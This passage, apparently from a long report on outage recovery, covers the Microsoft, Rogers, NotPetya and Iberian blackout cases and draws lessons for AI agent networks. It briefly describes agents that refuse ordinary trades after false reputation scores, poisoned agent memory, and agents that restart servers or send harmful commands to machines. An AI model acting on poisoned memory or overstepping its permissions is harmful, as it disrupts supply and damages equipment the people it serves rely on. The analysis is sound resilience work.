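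Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely, and the backup network was down too. Many of their diagnostic tools had stopped working because they needed name lookup. The New York Times reported that some employees could not enter their offices because their badges no longer worked. Facebook sent engineers to the data centres to restart the equipment by hand, which took time because the company had made the buildings hard to enter and the routers hard to alter. The engineers then restored services gradually, since a sudden return of traffic could have caused new crashes.

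On 8 July 2022 Rogers, one of Canada's largest telecoms companies, lost its mobile and internet services for about 26 hours, affecting more than 12 million customers. Staff had removed a filter from some routers during an upgrade, and the resulting flood of routing data crashed the routers at the core of the network. According to a review by the consultancy Xona Partners for the Canadian regulator, the network that Rogers used to manage its equipment ran over the same core, so engineers could not connect remotely or read the error logs. They took about 14 hours to identify the cause.

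Rogers employees also used Rogers phones, so in the first hours the people in charge of the response could hardly talk to one another. The company sent out SIM cards from rival operators, and engineers went to the sites to reach the routers directly. Rogers has since built a separate management network.

### Microsoft in November 2026

In the Microsoft outage, most of the repair tools ran but did not suit the failure. Email stopped at 16:20 UTC on 12 November. *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026* (Redmond, 2026) gives the official length as 23 hours and 50 minutes, although email began to reach Redmond's own organisation again after nearly 18 hours.

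Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) traces the outage to a hidden defect in the Windows software on the gateway servers that connect users to Exchange Online, the company's email service. The defect made a server freeze under heavy load. Three ordinary conditions coincided that day: maintenance had taken some servers out of use, traffic from the chat service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak.

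Nearly 14% of the capacity was missing, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), so each remaining server carried about 16% more load than usual even before the Teams traffic arrived. Whenever a server froze, an automatic system moved its connections to healthy servers, which then froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding.

Restarting the servers did not help, because waiting traffic swamped each one as soon as it came back, much as the backlog did in the AWS outage. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Microsoft had not designed its automated recovery for such a broad failure. Its normal rollback process could not quickly reverse a change made in July. Engineers wrote a new update, began to install it 15 hours after the outage started, and brought servers back in batches.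 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* adds that Microsoft cleared the email backlog before it declared the incident resolved at 04:15 UTC on 14 November.

To find out whether a rollback tool can undo old changes, staff have to run a drill in which they try to reverse a change from several months ago, because a dependency list would not reveal the problem.

The engineers also struggled to keep track of their own work. They exchanged more than 11,000 messages in 11 Teams chats, according to Reuters' *Microsoft declares ‘Code Red’ after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026). That averages about one message every eight seconds over the outage. The data they needed for a diagnosis was scattered across several internal tracking systems (Castro, *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means*, 2026). They also depended on Teams, which the outage affected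 too. Its chats kept working for most people, but if they had failed completely, the responders would have needed another channel in the middle of the diagnosis.

An outage can also disable the tools customers use for repairs. Microsoft's list of affected services includes Defender and Intune, which companies use to protect and manage their computers. The National CIO Review's *Microsoft Restores 365 Services After Hours of Disruption* reports that, in another outage, the page where administrators manage their users was intermittently unavailable.

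Microsoft now wants to resolve worldwide failures within an hour. According to Castro, its plans include shedding excess load, keeping each region's traffic separate, and recovering faster. Landymore (2026) reports from the same memos, in *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage*, that the company also intends to use more AI agents to search through data and help engineers diagnose failures.

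Better diagnosis alone could not have met the one-hour goal. Engineers began installing the fix 15 hours into the outage and spent the remaining 8 hours and 50 minutes installing it and bringing servers back. An agent that found the cause and wrote the fix instantly would have shortened the outage to about nine hours, assuming recovery took just as long. Shortening the recovery depends on measures such as load shedding, which keep restarted servers from freezing again.

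### The other outages of that month

Several other organisations had outages in the same week. On 13 November a router fault in Arkansas disrupted communications and radar data at the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control. Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights, according to *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026). The agency stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours, the longest such stop in 25 years, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). A software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on 16 November. Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency had failures the next day.

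The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack. AI tools are finding security flaws faster than staff can safely fix them, which may be the common background to some of the outages. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some NSA systems did not restart after staff installed fixes for the PHP flaws. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team also blamed botched fixes for that week's bank outages. The PHP fixes don't explain the Microsoft outage, because the defect behind it dates from July, three months before the PHP alert. The FAA traced its failure to a router.

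An outage can delay the repair of an unrelated one if one organisation's emergency plan relies on another's service. For example, a company that planned to coordinate by Microsoft email when its own network failed would have had neither on the morning of 13 November.

### When AI agents do the diagnosing

A repair agent also belongs on the list, because it runs only while other services keep working. Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, failed in the 12 November outage, and users lost ChatGPT in the Amazon outage of 2025. A repair agent on the same infrastructure could have stopped just when engineers needed it. Microsoft's new agents would help in a repeat of the November outage only if they can run without the services that failed.

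An operator can avoid this loop by keeping a repair agent on another company's cloud and sending it copies of the logs while everything still works. To make changes as well as read logs, the agent also needs access that doesn't depend on the normal login service. Anyone who steals that emergency access could use it to cause an outage.

Repair can still depend on the failed system through a shared model, even when every machine is running. A repair agent built on the same model family as the agents in the hospital network may judge their refusals sensible and look elsewhere for the fault. Asking a second agent is only a partial check. Suppose two agents each name the right cause 70% of the time, independently of each other. Both are right 49% of the time and both are wrong 9% of the time. If they name the same wrong cause in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, the rate that Kim and colleagues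 found for language models in general, they agree on a wrong cause 5.4% of the time, so about one agreement in ten is mistaken. That share would be higher if the same evidence misled both agents, and lower if there were many possible causes.

AI agents did poorly on public tests of diagnosing outages in 2025. OpenRCA, a benchmark from Microsoft and several universities, gave agents logs and measurements from 335 failures in business software and asked them to find the cause. The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved about 11% of the cases. In IBM's ITBench, agents resolved about 14% of the simulated incidents in the system reliability category. Both results are now weak evidence of what agents can do, because agents have since improved so much on the Remote Labor Index.

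The evidence from 2026 is less direct, but it includes mistakes that would matter in an outage. The agents that Ezaki and colleagues studied trusted an out-of-date status report, which is common during an outage. The lasting errors in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* suggest that an agent may stick with a wrong initial diagnosis. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI is not yet as good at fixing bugs as at exploiting them, though he was giving an opinion about writing fixes, not measuring how well agents handle outages.

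Agents are likely to help most where the logs are complete but too long or scattered for people to read in time, as they were at Microsoft. They would have helped little in the first hours at Rogers, when nobody could reach the logs. OpenRCA does not test agents without access to logs, since it gives them the data they need.

Letting agents make the repairs adds another danger. Landymore notes that Meta and Amazon have both had serious incidents after an AI agent malfunctioned or somebody used one recklessly. At Microsoft, an agent with permission to restart frozen servers could have kept restarting them while the waiting traffic froze them again. It would be safer to let the agent read everything but require a person to approve any action that affects more than a few machines.

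Faster repair also means more changes, and any change can break something. If one fix in 1,000 causes an outage, a company that installs 100 fixes a month has about a 10% chance of an outage from them each month. At 1,000 fixes a month, the chance is about 63%. Forlini quotes Amit Shah, the founder of an AI company, who calls the recent botched fixes a failure of implementation because the person who approves a fix doesn't see which systems it touches. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance thinks the disruption is a necessary phase that should ease once companies have repaired the underlying flaws. He may be right about the long run, but companies are installing many fixes now, so a company that adopts repair agents needs a tested way to undo their changes.

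### Why all these outages ended

The Google, Facebook, Rogers and Microsoft outages all ended within about 26 hours. The 22 self-sustaining failures that Huang and colleagues collected also ended, most within hours. This is good evidence that a circular dependence usually delays a repair without making it impossible. The failure is permanent only if nothing outside the circular dependence can reach the failed service. Google and Facebook had sites that engineers could travel to, and Rogers could borrow its rivals' phone networks.

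These companies also had advantages that others may lack. Their equipment was intact, their engineers still understood it, and most of the data had survived. Deliberate erasure would have made the repair much harder. Large companies can send people to a dozen sites in a day, and they publish reports afterwards. A small company that never gets back into its systems may close, and its failure is unlikely to appear in any collection of outages.

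A short outage can also do permanent harm, because some emergencies, such as heart attacks, need help within minutes. Hospitals with seven days of stock could have waited out any of these four outages, but during the Rogers outage many customers could not call 911 because their phones stayed connected to Rogers towers instead of switching to another network.

An agent ecosystem may have less outside help to draw on than Rogers did. If every Canadian phone company had relied on the core network that failed, rival SIM cards would not have worked either. The 240 owners in the hospital network have the advantage of separate staff and buildings, but they share one registry, and a repair agent any of them brings in may well run on one of the same two model families.

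An audit of that network could find that the reputation service's engineers rely on a repair agent that gets its tools through the shared registry, which serves only agents with good scores. If the scores collapsed, the repair agent would lose its tools along with the other agents. Engineers who can log in directly to the reputation service's machines could bypass this loop and suspend the scores within hours.

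They must then tell the owners that it is safe to trade again. If the agents still refuse anything from badly rated partners, they can't pass this message on, so people have to telephone. Ten people spending 15 minutes on each call could reach all 240 organisations in six hours, if somebody has printed the phone numbers beforehand.

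## Can erased systems and data be restored?

Most of the data survived the outages at Google, Facebook, Rogers and Microsoft. A wiper, malicious software that erases data or makes it unreadable, may leave engineers with nothing to repair when they get back into the system, so they have to rebuild it from copies.

Two measures describe how well a rebuild went. The recovery time is the repair time. The recovery point is the latest moment the restored data cover, and anything recorded after it is lost. If a company copies its data every midnight and a wiper strikes at 6 pm, the recovery point is 18 hours before the attack. Extra technicians can shorten the recovery time but can't move the recovery point. Staff can sometimes re-enter lost orders from paper or from a customer's records.

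Two organisations in Estonia recovered to different extents after ransomware attacks. *Ransomware victims*, by the country's cybersecurity authority, RIA, describes a health care college whose server was encrypted in June 2024. The college had a recent backup and restored its files by the next day. RIA's *Ransomware* describes a family medical centre where the attackers encrypted the backups too. The newest readable copy dated from 2021, and experts restored only part of the data.

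### The order of recovery

Recovery from a wiper follows a fixed order, because each step depends on the one before it.

1. Staff disconnect the machines from one another and find out how the wiper spreads. Otherwise it will erase the machines they have just repaired.
2. They rebuild the login system, which records who may use which machine, and change the passwords so that the intruders can't return.
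3. They restore data from copies that predate the damage.
4. They reinstall the computers that people use, from a clean master copy.
5. They reconnect everything in stages, starting with the services that people need most.

Step 4 usually involves the most labour, but it is also the easiest to speed up. If 500 technicians reinstall 45,000 computers and each computer takes 30 minutes, the work comes to

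45,000 × 0.5 / 500 = 45 hours per person

or just under four days at 12 hours a day. With 1,000 technicians it takes less than two days. But if the login system takes nine days to rebuild and the computers have to wait for it, doubling the technicians only cuts the total from about 13 days to 11.

### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, attackers released data-wiping malware called NotPetya through the update mechanism of M.E.Doc, the standard accounting software for firms doing business in Ukraine, according to Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017*. Western governments blame Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU.

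NotPetya spread inside a company's network without anyone opening a file. It exploited a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed in March, and it used passwords from each infected computer's memory to log in to others, so one computer without the fix could expose many that had it. It then encrypted the index used to find files on a disk and displayed a ransom demand. Paying was pointless because the program kept no key to reverse the encryption.

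NotPetya entered the network of the Danish shipping company Maersk through M.E.Doc, which was installed on one computer in its Odesa office, and crippled the network within seven minutes, according to WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018). Staff later found backups of almost all the individual servers, between three and seven days old, but none of the login directory. About 150 servers around the world each held a copy of the directory and constantly updated one another, so Maersk had treated them as backups for each other. That protects against the loss of a few servers, but NotPetya wiped all but one at once. The remaining server, in Ghana, had been taken offline by a power cut before the attack.

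According to WIRED, the connection from Ghana was too slow to send the data, so an employee carried the disk to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to London. Adam Banks, who led Maersk's technology team, remembers it as a Nigerian disk that the company jet collected in Lagos, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Lessons From Maersk’s Former CISO* (2025). In both accounts, Maersk rebuilt its network from the copy on that disk.

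Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said that after the NotPetya attack the company reinstalled 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, a job he thought would normally take six months (ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). Deloitte's *Delivering sustainable transformation* says rebuilding everything took five weeks, and WIRED reports that some staff worked on the recovery for almost two months. Ten days was therefore the time Maersk took to restore basic operation.

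Labour was probably not the main constraint on reinstalling the PCs. Banks recalls 10,000 people from Deloitte and IBM joining his own 2,000, although Deloitte counts only about 130 of its staff on the project. Even those 2,000 could have reinstalled the PCs with about 11 hours of work per person, and they trained sales and support staff to help. Restoring the login directory took nine days.

Other victims of NotPetya took longer to recover. A month after the attack, the American drug company Merck still had not restarted production of bulk ingredients for its medicines, and it later borrowed vaccine doses from a US government stockpile to fill orders. One of its researchers reportedly lost 15 years of work. TNT, FedEx's European delivery business, had restored nearly all its critical systems by September, but FedEx had warned investors in July that TNT might never recover all of its business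 data. By the companies' own estimates, the attack cost FedEx about $400 million and Maersk up to $300 million.

### Saudi Aramco, Kyivstar and Stryker

The Shamoon malware struck the Saudi state oil company, Aramco, on 15 August 2012 and wiped more than 35,000 PCs (Kubecka, *How to Implement IT Security after a Cyber Meltdown*, 2015). Accounts differ on how long recovery took. The chief executive soon announced that Aramco had restored about 30,000 workstations and that oil production had never stopped (TechWell, *Middle East Oil Companies Defend against Malware Attacks*, 2012). But CNNMoney's *The inside story of the biggest hack in history* (2015), which interviewed Kubecka, a security consultant who helped with the recovery, reported that Aramco took five months to bring its system back online. The early announcement may have covered basic office services and the later date a newly secured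 network. Aramco also bought 50,000 hard drives directly from the factories and paid extra to go ahead of other buyers, which few companies could afford.

Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, recovered much faster. Its president told Interfax-Ukraine that the attack of 12 December 2023 damaged 4,800 of the company's 5,000 virtual servers and destroyed about 70% of its virtual infrastructure (*Cyberattack in late 2023 destructs 70% of Kyivstar's virtual infrastructure*, 2024). Most services were back on 14 December, according to The Record's *Ukraine telecom cyberattack one of ‘highest-impact’ hacks of the war*, and all of them by 20 December. It probably helped that a virtual server is a kind of file, so engineers can create thousands of them by script without visiting any machine.

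On 11 March 2026, a wiper attack erased 40,000 laptops at Stryker, an American medical device maker that supplies hospitals, and stopped its ordering, shipping and manufacturing, Healthcare Dive reported. Stryker prioritized restoring its ordering and shipping systems, according to its *Customer Updates* (2026), and operations resumed in the first week of April. A hospital with seven days of stock and no other source would have run out at least two weeks earlier.

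### Beget, November 2026

Beget, one of Russia's largest web hosting companies, recovered only part of its customers' data after a cyberattack. On the night of 2 November, attackers entered the systems Beget uses to manage its servers and ran scripts that erased data, as Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Cyberattack wipes cloud data at major Russian hosting provider Beget*. Staff then had to inspect more than 1,000 servers by hand.

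Recovery depended largely on which service a customer used. Savenko (2026) reports in the Russian article *Beget восстанавливает сайты после кибератаки, но часть данных уже потеряна* that dedicated servers that customers ran themselves were back the same day. By 5 November Beget had restored 60% of the servers that host many small websites each, and it expected to recover all the sites on them. It had to recreate its cloud platform almost from scratch, starting with the management services.

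Customers who rented virtual servers lost the most. The attack destroyed all full-machine backups, and only about half of these customers had copies of individual files. Beget also lost recent internal records of which account had bought which service, and staff had to reconstruct them, as Otkrytye Sistemy reported in *Beget сообщил об уничтожении своей облачной инфраструктуры* (2026). For customers with neither a file backup nor their own archive, the loss is strictly irreversible.

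### CrowdStrike's faulty update

Mass repair is much simpler when the data are intact. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing on restart before they could download the correction. Somebody had to start each of these in a special mode and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a recovery key, and some organisations kept those keys on servers that had crashed too.

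Repairing 8.5 million computers at 15 minutes each takes about 2.1 million hours, or more than 1,000 years of full-time work for one person. Yet about 97% of the affected computers were running again within a week, because thousands of organisations repaired their own machines at the same time. The delay still did damage. Delta Air Lines, for example, cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

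### Data that never came back

The Danish hosting company CloudNordic announced in August 2023 that most of its customers had lost all the data they kept with it, according to SecurityWeek's *Hosting Provider CloudNordic Loses All Customer Data in Ransomware Attack*. The attackers had encrypted both of its backup systems. Datacenter Forum's *Ransomware attack wipes all servers of Denmark's CloudNordic* reports that CloudNordic's best guess was that the infection happened while staff were moving servers between data centres. The move connected already infected machines to the internal network from which CloudNordic managed all its servers and backups. Unlike the NotPetya attackers, these attackers may have had a working key, but CloudNordic refused to pay for it.

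On 26 September 2025, a lithium battery caught fire at a government data centre in Daejeon, South Korea, while a worker was moving batteries away from the servers as a safety measure. The accident stopped 709 government systems, and the last was restored after 95 days, according to the National AI Strategy Committee (2026) in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*. Staff told the committee that many systems had no standby site, so they had to restore backups by hand and wait for new equipment. They initially counted only 647 affected systems because the fire had also taken down the program that listed them.

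The fire directly destroyed 96 systems, and 95 had backups, according to TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way*. The exception was G-Drive, which held 858 terabytes of files for 125,000 officials. In The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*, an interior ministry official described it as large, slow storage that the government had not backed up. The ministry said G-Drive's structure did not allow external backups. Final reports probably survive because officials also filed them in a separate approval system, but drafts and working notes that existed only on G-Drive are gone.

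Cost partly explains why operators go without better protection. For 2026, the South Korean government budgeted 212 billion won to run 13 systems in two places at once, or about 16 billion won each. Copying the stored data of another 121 systems to a second site will cost 94 billion won, or about 0.8 billion each. Running a system in two places is meant to restore it within an hour with no loss of data, while copying its data allows one to five days for recovery and loses a few minutes of data.

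Default backup settings also affect whether data can be restored. Yandex, a Russian technology company, permanently lost 2.84% of customer data after Ukrainian strikes on its data centres in 2026, because the equipment was too badly damaged and the platform held no backup copies (Slashdot's *Ukraine Strikes Cause Permanent Data Loss at Russia's Yandex Cloud* (2026)). Yandex has since changed its default backup settings, according to Udinmwen's *Strikes on 20-petaflop supercomputers ignite foreign cloud migration* (2026).

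### When a copy is good enough

The size of the damage does not explain why some of these organisations recovered their data and others did not. Maersk rebuilt 45,000 PCs, while a much smaller company, CloudNordic, could not recover its customers' files.

Recovery depended mostly on having a copy that the attack or fire could not reach. Ropes & Gray's *When Cyberwar Hits the Corporate Home Front* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, recommends copies that are offline, unalterable or on a separate part of the network. The number of copies matters less. If two copies each have a 10% chance of destruction and their risks are independent, both are lost 1% of the time. But if one administrator's password can erase both, and a thief gets that password 10% of the time, the second copy adds almost no protection.

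The copy must also be older than the fault. A company that keeps daily backups for R days and discovers an intruder after D days has a clean copy only if R is greater than D. Ukraine's cybersecurity chief told Reuters that Kyivstar's attackers had been inside since at least May 2023, seven months before they struck (The Moscow Times, 2024). Other attackers spent two months inside a Ukrainian grain company before wiping its data (The Insider, *GRU-linked hackers wiped data at Ukrainian grain company after two-month intrusion*, 2026). A company that kept 30 days of backups would have had no clean copy in either case.

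Ordinary companies can usually work around this problem by reinstalling their programs from the publishers' originals and restoring only data, such as invoices, from the latest backup. The restored data may contain errors, but it rarely lets an intruder back in.

### Agents' memories

This workaround is less reliable for AI agents, because an agent's memory is data that also steers its behaviour. A vendor can reinstall the language model and surrounding software from originals, but nobody has an original of what the agent has learned since. A note in its memory such as "this supplier sends forged certificates" changes what the agent buys, whether or not the note is true. Any backup of the AI Village memory file that wrongly accused Claude Code would have preserved the accusation.

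Editing the memory is possible but difficult. Staff can search for a known falsehood, but they may miss conclusions the agent drew from it that don't mention it. For example, after reading the note about forged certificates, the agent may have recorded a different supplier as the preferred source of oxygen.

Groups of agents also learn conventions that no single memory fully contains. Suppose the suppliers' agents have learned that one hospital means 50 items by "a standard pack", while other hospitals mean 100. If that hospital erases its agent's memory, the agent can relearn the convention from the suppliers' agents. But if all the owners erase their agents' memories on the same day, the convention disappears, much as Maersk's directory nearly did when NotPetya wiped every connected copy.

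Resetting the agents one at a time preserves the useful conventions but can also preserve the fault. The agents in De Marzo's groups had no memory, so they were in effect reset before every choice, and they still followed the majority. A clean agent that joins a network where others hold a false belief may pick it up within a few exchanges. Owners would have to isolate the reset agents from the others, as engineers do with reinstalled computers. No public case yet shows how well this works with agents from different companies.

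Suppose the false complaints in the hospital network began ten days before anybody noticed them, and the reputation service keeps seven days of backups. Every backup then contains wrong scores. If the service also kept each complaint with its date and sender, engineers could delete the false ones and recalculate the scores without a clean backup.

The agents' notes would still advise against the suppliers that had bad scores. Rolling every agent back by ten days would remove those notes, but it would also erase the record of ten days of genuine orders, so hospitals might order the same medicines twice. Editing the notes by hand would avoid this. If each of the 240 owners has one agent and a person needs two hours to check its notes, the work would take 480 hours, or three eight-hour days for a team of 20. If each owner checked its own agent, they could all finish in a morning, but they would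 first need to know which suppliers the false complaints named.

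## Has anything physical been destroyed?

Kyivstar's engineers could recreate its virtual servers by script, but replacements for damaged machines have to be manufactured, delivered and installed, and the customer may first have to wait in the factory's queue. A failure that damages equipment can therefore last for years after the software is working again.

### How long replacements take

Transformers, which raise the voltage of electricity for long-distance transmission and lower it again near customers, are among the slowest items to replace. Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025) gives average waits for transformers in the second quarter of 2025.

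| Equipment | What it does | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Generator step-up transformer | Raises the voltage of a power plant's output | 143 weeks |
| Power transformer | Changes the voltage between parts of the grid | 128 weeks |
| Switchgear | Connects, disconnects and protects circuits | 44 weeks |

The waits were still long in 2026, up to four years for high-capacity transformers, according to PwC analysts (pv magazine USA, 2026). Four years earlier, a transformer took about six months to arrive (Tuddenham, 2026, *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*).

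Factories cannot simply build large transformers in advance. They make an average of only about 1.3 units of each design, and the largest weigh about 400 tons (Pereira, 2026, *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*). Only one American mill produces the special steel for transformer cores. US factories met 20% of the country's demand for large transformers in 2025, according to RMI's *Solving the Gridlock*. The US Department of Energy plans to spend up to $375 million on the supply chain and hopes to cut lead times by up to 10% (Jereza, 2026, *Strengthening America's Grid Supply Chain*). A 10% cut would shorten a 128-week wait to about 115 weeks.

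Utilities keep some spare transformers and share them through industry schemes. In *Strategic Transformer Reserves*, a review by the US government's audit office (GAO), utilities named supply constraints as their most pressing problem in keeping enough large transformers in use and in reserve. A spare also helps only where it fits, which is a serious limit because factories build few of each design.

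Engineers can restore service before the replacement equipment arrives if they can reroute power or bring in a mobile substation. The repair time is therefore however long the fastest workable substitute takes, which may be much less than the factory's lead time.

Spares protect against scattered faults much better than against simultaneous ones. Suppose a utility has 100 identical transformers and three spares, and each transformer has a 1% chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. More than three will fail in fewer than 2% of years. But if a single mistake destroys ten transformers on the same day, seven sites have to wait for new ones to be built. Agents could cause this kind of simultaneous damage if many of them sent the same bad command.

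### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all grid power. The blackout affected about 60 million people, according to *Blackout and System Restoration on the Iberian Peninsula* (Linnert, Burlakin and colleagues, 2025). ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it in its *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) as Europe's most severe blackout in more than 20 years and the first that began with voltage rising too high.

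Power plants help control voltage by supplying or absorbing reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Absorbing it lowers the voltage. When the voltage rose that day, some plants disconnected to protect their equipment. With those plants no longer absorbing reactive power, the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Automatic systems then cut off customers, the standard response to a shortage of generation. This could not stop the collapse, because it reduced the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines push the voltage up.

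In Spain's blackout, the grid first lost about 2.5 gigawatts, equal to a tenth of the country's demand, over 21 seconds. The rest of the system collapsed in another 12 seconds, according to the Spanish government's *Análisis de las circunstancias que concurrieron en el cero eléctrico*.

The blackout resembles a collective failure of agents, since each disconnection protected one plant and made matters worse for the others. But not every device worked as it should have. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. According to Gouverneur (2025), in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*, the first transformer to disconnect did so when the grid beside it was at 417.9 kilovolts, although Spain's upper limit was 435.

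Power returned quickly. The first Spanish substation was live again at 12:43, with electricity from France, according to the grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025). About 51% of demand was restored by 23:00, all the transmission substations were live by 04:00 the next morning, and 99.95% of demand was restored by 07:00. The Spanish government's full report puts the end of the restoration at 14:36, about 26 hours after the collapse.

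That speed is good evidence that the equipment was largely intact, because a grid that had lost many large transformers would have waited months or years for parts. The protection that spread the blackout probably also kept it short by preventing damage. For most equipment, settings that are too sensitive are better than settings that are too loose, because people can reverse an unnecessary shutdown within a day or so, while loose settings let machines burn out.

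News reports did, however, link several deaths in Spain to the blackout, including three members of one family poisoned by fumes from a generator at home. A loss of power can also destroy equipment that needs constant cooling. Linnert and colleagues report that four Spanish nuclear reactors were running when the power failed at 12:33, and that emergency generators kept them cool while they shut down. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, a tsunami flooded the emergency generators, and three reactor cores melted.

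### How to restart a dead grid

Most power plants need electricity to start, because their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a total blackout, the grid cannot supply any until some plants are running. The procedure for restarting the grid, called black start, relies on a few plants that can start alone, such as a hydroelectric plant that needs only a battery and a gate to let the water in, or a gas plant with its own diesel generator.

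Operators first open switches to divide the dead grid into sections. A self-starting plant then energises one line to a second plant, which uses the power to start. As output grows, operators reconnect customers in small blocks to keep supply and demand in balance. The result is an island, a small grid that runs by itself. When several islands are steady, operators join them and then reconnect everyone else.

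The blocks have to be small because a lone plant has little momentum. When customers add a demand of ΔP megawatts, the frequency f₀, which is 50 hertz in Europe, at first falls at a rate of

f₀ΔP / (2HS)

Here S is the capacity of the running generators in megawatts, and H is the number of seconds for which the energy in their spinning parts could supply full output. At a plant of 159 megawatts with H = 3, a block of 10 megawatts makes the frequency fall by about 0.52 hertz a second. The plant's controls must let in more water within about two seconds, before the frequency reaches 49 hertz, where European grids normally start to cut off customers. On a grid of 25,000 megawatts, the same block lowers the frequency by only 0.003 hertz a second.

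Spain began its restart with help from its neighbours. France supplied 700 megawatts within minutes of reconnecting and later up to 2,000, and Morocco supplied 900, according to Linnert and colleagues. Spanish operators also started their own plants, and after some failed attempts they had eight islands running by 15:30, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal began with two of its own plants, a gas-fired plant and the 159-megawatt hydroelectric plant at Castelo de Bode, and restored its transmission grid in just under 12 hours.

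Portugal is the better guide to a blackout that also hits neighbouring grids. Its gas plant is kept only as a reserve and sells no electricity in the market, so somebody had to pay for it during the years when nobody needed it. Plants that rarely start without power from the grid may also fail when they have to. The final report on the blackout calls for black-start tests every three years or after significant changes to certain controls, according to Digital Substation.

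A power grid is harder to restart once the batteries in its substations run out. These batteries keep switches and communications working during a blackout, but they usually last hours, not days. Once they are flat, staff have to visit the sites.

### Software that broke machines

Before operators join two islands, their alternating currents must rise and fall in step. If the currents are out of step by an angle δ, the voltage across the open switch is

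2V sin(δ/2)

where V is the normal voltage. It is zero when the two sides are in step, and 2V when one peaks as the other bottoms out. Closing the switch then forces the heavy rotor of a generator into step almost at once, which can tear the machine apart.

In the 2007 Aurora test, engineers at the Idaho National Laboratory in the United States deliberately and repeatedly disconnected a generator from the grid and reconnected it out of step until it failed, according to EPRI, a research institute for the power industry. A 5,000-horsepower diesel engine drove the generator. The coupling between them broke, the engine seized, and the laboratory scrapped the whole unit, according to Control Global's *Aurora is real and still not being addressed*.

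Power Magazine reports that the engineers had not switched off the relays that check whether the two sides are in step. One explanation is that a switch that opens and closes again within a fraction of a second can do damage before slower protection reacts. A protective device therefore counts as a limit only if somebody has tested it against the command in question.

Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It took over the controllers of the centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and ran them too fast and then far too slowly while showing operators recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of some 9,000 centrifuges. The damage was reversible because Iran built its own centrifuges and could replace them, and the plant's output soon recovered.

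Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, described another attack in its annual report for 2014. Intruders used deceptive emails to enter a steel mill's office network and moved from there to the production network. So many control components failed that staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered what the agency called massive damage. The BSI did not name the mill or say how long the repairs took.

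In all three cases, people deliberately used software against machines, and no AI agents were involved. The cases are evidence of what a bad command can do, but not much evidence of how often agents would send one by accident.

### Machines that agents can command

An auditor can start by listing all the equipment that agents can command and identifying the most harmful command each machine could receive. The list should include machines that agents can reach without permission. The steel mill's attackers had no permission to control a furnace, but they reached it through the office network.

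The next thing to look for is a limit that works without software, such as a fuse, a pressure relief valve or a thermostat wired directly to the power supply. Safety software is weaker protection, because a fault or an intruder can change it too. In 2017, malware called Triton got into the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The controllers shut the plant down, which exposed the attack, but the attackers had reached the equipment meant to prevent an explosion.

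If no such limit exists, the auditor compares the repair deadline with the time needed to replace the machine or find a substitute. Suppose one supplier in the hospital network lets its selling agent control three machines, and its customers have seven days of stock.

| Machine | Most harmful command | Limit without software | Time to replace what is lost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold store | Freeze the insulin, which ruins it | None | 60 days | Too late |
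| Oxygen compressor | Run until it overheats | Switch that cuts the power | 90 days | The compressor survives |
| Labelling machine | Jam the rollers | None | 3 days | In time |

The compressor would take longest to replace, but the cold store is the problem. A separate thermostat that cuts off the cooling before the temperature falls to freezing would solve it.

Companies gave agents limited jobs in 2026, so most were still some way from controlling physical machinery. Scientists, though, have connected language-model agents to laboratory robots since 2023. Other kinds of AI also run some industrial equipment. Google, for example, has let an AI system adjust the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018, while a separate control system checks each instruction against set limits. Those checks are also software, so they reduce the risk but do not replace physical protections such as fuses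 and relief valves.

Agents could also strain equipment they do not control. ENTSO-E found that fast changes in the output of some Spanish power plants caused fast changes in voltage. Agents that trade electricity could cause similar swings by all reacting to a price at the same moment, even without access to a power plant. Protective devices would probably disconnect the equipment before it broke, which would cause a blackout but not destroy the grid.

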